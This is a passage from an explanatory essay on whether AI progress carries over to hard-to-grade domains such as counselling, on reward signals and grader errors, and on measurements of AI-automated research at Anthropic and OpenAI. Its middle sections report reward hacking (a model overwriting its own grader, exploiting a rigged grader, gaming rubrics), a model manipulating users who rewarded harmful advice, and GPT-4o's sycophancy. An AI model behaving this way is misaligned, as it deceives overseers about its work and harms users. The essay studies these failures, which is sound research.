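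Any common cause that raises many scores at once will produce a general factor, so *g* need not be a general ability that carries gains in coding over to counselling. Model size is one such cause. Cheng and colleagues list 17 benchmark scores for three pairs of models. Each pair has one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, both from the same project. The larger model scored higher in 48 of the 51 comparisons. These results amount to a strong general factor, and they show that extra size helps almost everywhere, but not that practice in one domain helps another.

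Among 32-billion-parameter models, however, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, against 34.9% for the Guru model. On logic-grid puzzles, which Guru's training included, the Guru model scored 45.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5%.

Companies can also produce a general factor by training on everything at once. In its blog post announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and consistent gains in every one. The scores would have risen together even if training in one domain had not helped any other. Most benchmarks are also easy to check, as Wei observed, so counselling could lag far behind and barely affect the statistics.

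### Removing one domain from training

Moonshot also provided more informative evidence by training a version of the same model without one subject, security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both when training the public version but kept ordinary coding tasks.

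The company then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an official British and American evaluation had also found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking.

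K3.1 Pro therefore kept about five sixths of its improvement over K3 without the training material aimed most directly at the skill. This is good evidence of transfer in a model near the frontier, but only between closely related skills. Finding and exploiting a flaw draws heavily on reading and writing code, which the model had practised extensively. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it could keep whatever K3 had already learned about security, and a filter may miss some relevant material. The 9.5-point drop also understates the effect of the removal, since the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Repeating the experiment with counselling, by removing all conversational training and keeping everything else, would be a much better test of the forecast.

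### Language models and robots

Robotics looks much further from text and code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry in the washing machine.

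The test shows that general models can control a body to a useful extent, but not where the skill came from, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, briefly topped a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised robot models, although it had to pause for seconds between movements. OpenAI had advertised the model's ability to operate computers and build 3D models. If OpenAI trained Astra on such tasks, the robotics skill would have transferred from similar spatial work rather than from mathematics or ordinary coding.

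*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, provides better evidence about the source. It reports that a chat model with no robotics training can, on a good run, slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze or move a plate onto a stove. Results depended heavily on how the researchers connected the model to the robot. When models had to issue each movement of a robot arm, the best completed 5.5% of tasks. They did much better when they could instruct a separate, already trained controller. Writing a program to control the robot also helped, and several models could balance the four-legged robot this way. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position.

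Better coding may help robotics without much gain in general ability, because a model that programs well can write software that does part of the robot's work. Few parts of a counselling session can be handled this way. Robot tasks also have checkable results, such as whether a dish is in the rack, and developers can rerun a simulation as often as they like. Success with robots would therefore show that gains can spread to an unfamiliar kind of task, but not that they can spread to tasks whose quality is a matter of opinion.

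### One curve or two

In mid-2026, Anthropic argued that progress is unlikely to stall because, it claimed, every measured capability has followed the same curve. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord instead expected tasks that are hard to check to follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview that the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among 14 common errors in forecasting.

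The crux is how much a rising curve reveals about where it will end. Progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off follows an S-curve, and S-curves with different plateaus can look alike at first. Take these two, with time *t* in arbitrary units:

*A*(*t*) = 100 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

*B*(*t*) = 60 / (1 + 0.6e^(−*t*))

At *t* = −3 the first curve is at 4.7% and the second at 4.6%, and at *t* = −2 they are at 11.9% and 11.0%. By *t* = 2 they are at 88% and 55%, and the second has almost stopped rising. Anthropic's observation that no curve has bent yet is therefore weak evidence about any skill still near the bottom of its curve. Anthropic accepts part of this point, writing in its essay that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves and that good research judgement might not come from more computing power and data.

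The observation is stronger evidence for skills where performance is already high. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If that figure is right, any plateau for those tasks is at least 76%. But another copy of Claude judged the successes, and running a program at least partly shows whether it works, whereas Ord's prediction is about tasks with no such check.

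The experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* is the closest thing to a controlled test of a lower plateau, and it partly supports each side. Gains on open-ended tasks leveled off when a verifier graded the work, as Ord would expect. Replacing the verifier with a reward model raised those gains, so at least part of the limit came from the grader rather than the tasks. If larger models behave the same way, soft-feedback domains will stay on a lower curve only as long as nobody can build a good enough grader for them.

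## Can domains with soft feedback be given a training signal?

Without an automatic check, a developer can grade attempts using other tools, mainly a model of people's preferences, an expert's reference answer, a written rubric, a simulated client, or the behaviour of real users. Each produces a score, and training then proceeds much as it does with a test suite. The methods differ in how often the score is wrong and in whether the model being trained can learn to exploit the errors.

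### Preference models

To build a preference model, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give every answer a score, *s*, that reproduces those choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people would choose A about 73% of the time. The preference model can then grade any number of new answers without further human ratings, and it works for letters of condolence as well as for contracts.

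The weakness of a model trained on people's choices is that it learns whatever tends to accompany those choices, including superficial features. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people making the choices as examples. People's choices also conflict, and *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites disagreement on 30% to 50% of subtle comparisons.

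### Reference answers

In many subjects no simple program can check an answer, but an expert has already written a correct one. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, collected 638,000 multiple-choice university exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, chemistry, economics and education. They removed the wrong options, so a model had to answer in its own words. A second model judged whether the first model's final answer matched the expert's.

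Two graders, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, agreed closely on these questions, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. On school mathematics it was above 0.86, so when the graders had a reference answer, they agreed about as well on economics or medicine as on mathematics.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 of the questions. One version used a simple rule that looked for the reference text in the answer. Another used a small grader model, whose reward increased with its confidence in a match. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

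| | Before training | Rule as grader | Model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 16.3 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| Social sciences | 14.9 | 26.6 | 32.8 |
| Humanities | 15.2 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| Applied sciences | 13.3 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| All questions | 15.0 | 24.2 | 31.2 |

The humanities gained slightly more than the sciences, which suggests that having a reference answer matters more than the subject. The quality of the grader mattered too. In a separate test with more data, results with the rule fell from 26.2% with 20,000 training questions to 16.9% with 100,000, while results with the grader model rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

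But all these questions came from exams, and examiners choose questions that have a definite answer. A psychology exam can test whether someone knows what a type of therapy involves, but it can't supply the correct reply to a particular grieving client, because many replies would be good and nobody has written them down.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric suits questions that have many good answers. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each by importance. A second model, the judge, decided which criteria an answer met. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria.

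Suppose a user asks about chest pain. The rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to advising an emergency call, 0.7 to asking about other symptoms, 0.3 to explaining possible causes and 0.9 to avoiding false reassurance. An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. This is the same kind of partial credit that helped in the 14-requirement experiment, except that a model now decides whether the answer meets each requirement.

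The researchers tested rubrics on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained copies of one model on about 3,500 conversations and tested them on another 1,000. When the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it had a rubric written without one. The best result, 35.9%, came from rubrics that a model wrote with the reference answer in view. The physicians' rubrics did about as well, at 34.8%. Models can therefore take over much of the work of writing rubrics, but they do it better with an expert's answer to start from.

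HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a model could score well on it by learning to satisfy rubrics without giving better medical advice. A much smaller gain carried over to a multiple-choice science test, where grading didn't depend on a judge's taste.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. Good answers then pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the gap between their average rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the general formula:

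*J* = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

For a given amount of noise, the number of samples needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. At *J* = 0.6, training therefore needs roughly 2.8 times as many samples (1/0.6²) as at *J* = 1. At *J* = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below zero, training on them makes the model worse.

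Training can often tolerate random errors in the rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a Qwen model's test score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. However, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

Systematic grading errors are more dangerous than random ones because training teaches the model to exploit them. In another experiment, researchers rigged a grader of arithmetic problems to accept any answer containing the word "python". If one attempt in a group of eight contains the word and the other seven fail, it gets the same advantage of +2.65 as a correct answer would. The word then becomes more common in later attempts, which earn more reward and reinforce it further. The model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under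 an accurate grader. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it. An error that is very rare at first can therefore do more damage than frequent random ones, provided that the model can trigger it at will and doing so earns enough reward.

### Reward hacking

Checkable tasks are also prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. One reason is that a test suite covers only what its writer thought of. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair bugs in real software, and Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled. In another study, a model that could overwrite its own grader learned to do so in 99.9% of attempts, while solving 1.2% of the problems. Even a proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may mistranslate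 the original problem.

Reward hacks are easier to fix in software because, once somebody notices one, a programmer can add a test that catches it. One automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a flaw in a rubric is harder to find and to fix.

They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. In medicine, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically the judge had credited an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or a claim that the answer only hinted at. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B,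 the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the three models used the rubrics to compare medical answers, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should contain.

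*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step so that no fixed template satisfies the judge. Other work, such as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plants faults on purpose to study reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind in which six of eight planted biases were exploited during training, the fastest after 68 steps.

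### Training a counselling chatbot

Developers train counselling chatbots on clients simulated by a second language model. In *RLVER* (2025), which trains models to be empathetic, the simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100 that changes after every reply, and the final score is the reward. A chatbot could earn this reward just by comforting the client, so *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) also rewards progress through the stages of counselling. Moving forward earns 0.5 points, or 2.5 if the client's emotion score is above 70 at the time.

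Real counselling clients may resist advice, change the subject or stop coming. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tries to make simulated clients more difficult in realistic ways. Four counsellors scored the simulated clients' reactions (inter-rater kappa 0.73), and their scores were used as the reward for training the simulator.

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, combined a simulated client with a rubric that therapists already use. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale scores a session from 0 to 6 on each of 11 skills in cognitive behavioural therapy, such as setting an agenda and agreeing homework. The researchers dropped two skills because clinicians agreed too little about them. A small model, Qwen3-4B, held four ten-turn sessions with each simulated client, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the transcripts:

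reward = sum of nine skill scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety failures

After 280 training updates, two clinicians rated sessions without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57. The average rate of safety failures, such as giving medical advice or not responding to a crisis, fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

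The run produced about 18,000 sessions. At 15 minutes each, scoring them by hand would have taken a clinician more than two years of full-time work, so the model judge made the training practical. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' scores, compared with 0.58 between clinicians. The judge was therefore about as good as a second clinician, on a scale where clinicians agree only moderately. It also scored 110 high-quality real sessions well above 23 low-quality ones.

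The experiment is good evidence that a soft-feedback domain can have a usable training signal, but weaker evidence that the signal leads to better counselling. Nobody in it was ill, so it could not measure recovery. The small model also started from a very low score and finished at roughly the level some larger general models reach with only a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would improve a leading model.

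Much also depends on how the designer sets the reward formula. One point on a single skill is worth 0.17, so failing to respond to a suicidal client lowers the reward by less than losing one point on agenda-setting does. Safety still improved, and the judge found more than three times as many failures without the penalty. But if a model had found a way to gain skill points by being less safe, the formula would have rewarded it.

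### Ratings, return visits and symptoms

Once a chatbot has real users, a developer can also learn from what they do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta tried this with its own assistant. Users could add a heart to a message, and did so for about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the assistant's reward. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its tone became bubblier and its helpfulness scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant started ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

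Return visits seem closer to what matters. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies. In counselling, it also isn't clear whether a return visit is good. A client may stop using the chatbot because it was useless or because the problem is solved, and one who returns every night for a year may have become dependent on it.

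A symptom questionnaire completed weeks later comes closest to measuring the real goal. The table gives rough judgements of how it compares with the other signals.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | Noise | Behaviour it would reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Seconds | Almost none | High: few people rate, and ratings can favour agreement | Warmth, flattery, cheerful goodbyes |
| Return visits | Days to weeks | Almost none | High: success and failure can both end the visits | Usefulness, but also dependence |
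| Simulated client's mood | Seconds | Low | Unknown for real clients | Whatever cheers up the simulator |
| Therapists' rubric, scored by clinicians | Hours to days | High | Medium | Good technique in the session |
| Therapists' rubric, scored by a model | Seconds | Low | Medium, with errors a model might exploit | Technique that shows in a transcript |
| Symptom questionnaires | Weeks to months | High | Very high for one client, low for the average of many | Recovery, or answers that resemble it |

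Questionnaires are too slow to replace the other signals. If each of TherapyGym's 280 updates had waited twelve weeks for questionnaire results, training would have taken about 65 years. Questionnaires are also noisy. If a new version of the chatbot improved symptoms by a fifth of a standard deviation more than the old one, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 400 clients on each version.

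A more realistic use is to correct a faster grader. A developer could train a model to predict later symptoms from transcripts, much as Meta predicted hearts, and use new questionnaires to detect when its predictions go wrong. How well this works depends on how often the corrections arrive. In the rigged arithmetic experiments, using a trustworthy grader at every tenth step was enough to overcome the milder hacks, but preventing a complete collapse required one at every second step. Twelve-week questionnaires can't provide corrections nearly that often, although a real grader's flaws may be harder to exploit than planted ones.

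### The GPT-4o update

Ratings are the easiest signal in the table to collect, and researchers had warned about them before any large failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded this support, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and still gave everyone else sensible advice. Using other models to filter out harmful conversations helped only partly, and the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation as a result.

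A milder version of this happened in a real product a few months later. On 25 April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

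The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode can't show how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

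It does show how users' approval can hide the side effects of training on it. Before the release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. OpenAI had used ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether it was ready. This would be a serious fault in a counselling chatbot, because a client who wants to avoid a painful subject may give the best ratings to one that lets them.

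### Will better models make better graders?

Optimists expect this problem to shrink as models improve. Ball, whose company develops a training method of this kind, argues that most requirements only seem subjective because nobody has spelled out the context. In Ball's study, five people judged 500 model outputs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 when they were asked whether an output was good medical advice, 0.73 when they were asked whether it recommended only approved drugs and mentioned reasons not to take them, and 0.98 with a fully explicit policy that a program could run. Ball also reports that larger models check such requirements more accurately, whereas human disagreement about preferences stays the same. On this view, soft domains become checkable one by one as people write down what they want and models become able to check it.

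Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support part of this. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three reference models on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-5 on 93%, and training with a stronger judge harmed the overall quality of answers much less. But Ball's rise in agreement came partly from changing the question, since people can agree that a chatbot mentioned only approved drugs and still disagree about whether its advice was good.

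The opposing view is that graders miss the same errors as the models they train, since both are language models that learned from similar text. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Adding judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, voting together, were equivalent to only about two independent judges. They also describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If that pattern is general, graders have to improve faster than the models they grade to stay equally reliable.

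*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks training signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and finds that researchers have demonstrated more improvement with the higher-ranked signals. This may be because signals near the top bring in information from outside the model. Even a small amount of such information can help a lot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, having correct answers to a well-chosen 20% of problems kept a model from collapsing while it graded itself on the rest.

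The two camps are partly talking about different errors. A better model will probably make fewer mistakes in judging whether a session meets a criterion, and the evidence for this is already fairly good. Choosing the right criteria is a separate problem, because a judge that applies a bad rubric perfectly still rewards the wrong thing. A stronger model might write better rubrics too, especially if it can draw on decades of therapy research. But somebody still has to ask clients how they are some months later to find out whether the sessions it scores highly are the ones that help.

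## How much of AI research is automated, and which parts?

Building a better grader for counselling is a research problem, so automated research might eventually help with it. How soon it helps depends on which parts of research AI systems already do well. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published measurements from inside the two AI companies.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and another rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August and at least collaborated in more than 90%, but did none of the measured work entirely alone.

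The index weights tasks by how long they take people (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). A morning of debugging therefore counts for far more than ten minutes spent deciding what to train next. A company could automate nearly all of its work, measured in hours, and still depend on people to set its direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure whether this work makes the models improve faster. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks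 about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a single score, which lets researchers compare an old model tested on easy benchmarks with a new one tested on hard benchmarks, as long as some models have taken both. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings roughly two years of the old progress, though this doesn't mean that models are twice as capable.

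Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, and METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching saturation, where the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The index could therefore rise twice as fast without AI improving any faster at counselling.

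METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution, instead of about 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

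A doubling alone would not show that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, so a new training method can apparently produce a jump of that size. METR's case that AI is the cause therefore depends on what it saw inside Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have some basis for believing in the speed-up, but they have to trust METR about its cause.

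The assessment also found that the AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast people work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, begins with the two sources of better models. One is training compute. The other is "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company get more capability from the same computing power. Because the two multiply together, their growth rates add:

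growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in compute multipliers

Suppose training compute and the multipliers each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three, so discoveries have to arrive three times as fast. If compute used to contribute only half as much as the multipliers, discoveries have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

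Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and this experimental compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra puts the labour speed-up at about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

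Cotra acknowledges that the result is sensitive to its inputs. With METR's figure of 1.4 in place of 2, and equal contributions from compute and multipliers, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 3 before allowing for discoveries becoming harder, compared with 9. If labour matters more than experiments, less labour is needed, and giving it an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5 reduces the 9 to about 5.

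Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate is a minimum for an earlier period, so it is compatible with Cotra's figure of ten but gives it little support.

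If Cotra is even roughly right, speeding up the labour several times has only doubled the pace of progress. A forecast that has AI research running five times faster would therefore assume far more automation than Anthropic had in October 2026. Cotra thinks that much automation could arrive quickly, because better models speed up work on the next ones, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

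### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail about which parts of the work its agents do. It sorts their output into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August. Code was the largest category at the start, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments after attendance had been falling.

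High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. That share may understate the role of planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision can take one sentence while carrying it out takes thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish a delegated task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, The Rundown AI reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Use of the agents grew even faster, with the median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rising from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI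 is doubling roughly every month*, but heavier use is weak evidence of how good the results are.

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The low figure is surprising because a program can check this code by measuring how fast the model responds and comparing its answers with those of the old version. So work that is checkable in principle doesn't always have a high success rate.

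One possible reason is that a fair test may need many expensive chips and realistic traffic, which makes each check slow and costly. The code may also have to fit a large system that the agent knows only partly. It also matters whether the agent gets one assignment or many attempts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes making existing AI systems faster as a checkable task on which companies have used agents productively. An agent that can try a thousand ways to speed up one calculation and keep the best can still fail when it has to solve a whole serving problem alone.

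All of these percentages depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If agents succeed at 60% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, their overall success rate is 23% when 26% of the delegated tasks are easy. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and make 72% of the tasks easy, the rate rises to 46%, which would match OpenAI's entire improvement without any change in the agents. The real agents almost certainly did improve, and task choice can also make improvement look smaller, since researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work. OpenAI's September report says its staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

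The comparison between kinds of work also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. They may hand over all their monitoring, including the uneventful nights, but only the serving problems they have already failed to solve. The gap between 79% and 25% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but it may partly reflect what researchers delegate as well as which skill is harder for AI.

Working without help is also a demanding standard, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one intervention by a person. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successful tasks and left out those with an uncertain outcome, which probably disproportionately excludes work whose quality is hard to judge.

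In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff had mixed views of the agents as researchers. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed, but they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

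### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' research judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so a model could not score well just by programming better. The test measured how much computing power a model's experiments used to make progress.

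Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as a baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline. The best model's efficiency relative to the baseline had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady until September, the best model in December 2025 was about 0.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts.

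In TasteVal, a model judged what to try next better than experts did, which is evidence against a simple division in which AI runs experiments and people choose them. But comparing their efficiency requires a way to score progress, so somebody must have already defined each task's goal.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), tested automated research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

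The researchers had already found ways to measure sycophancy and deception, even though judging either seems subjective, so the agents could change a model's training, measure the failure again and keep what worked. Comparing the best methods also favours agents because they can make a great many attempts. That is an advantage in practice, but it doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's. It is also unclear whether the same methods work on failures that nobody has learned to measure.

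### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests how well models judge proposals without experimental results to learn from. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50%, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

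With only 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct choices. Random guessing would get at least that many about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. The evidence that even this model beat chance is therefore weak, and its score is fairly far from the human estimate. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Small differences between models mean little on a test of this size, but these results don't show the rapid improvement seen in TasteVal.

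TasteVal and TASTE have similar names but measure different skills. Suppose the question is why a small model learns slowly. In a test like TasteVal, the AI being tested can guess that the data are at fault, run a small experiment to check, and try another explanation if the data are fine. In TASTE, the first guess is the answer, so the AI can't correct it through experiments.

TasteVal and TASTE also define success differently. TasteVal measures progress towards a given goal, while TASTE measures how well models match expert opinion on which of two projects is more worth doing. People reach only about 77% on TASTE, so some of the models' wrong answers may be defensible, and the test can't show which. Predicting what experts will think of a proposal is close to what a grader does in a soft-feedback domain, so the models' poor scores are relevant to whether they could supply the missing judgement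 there.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

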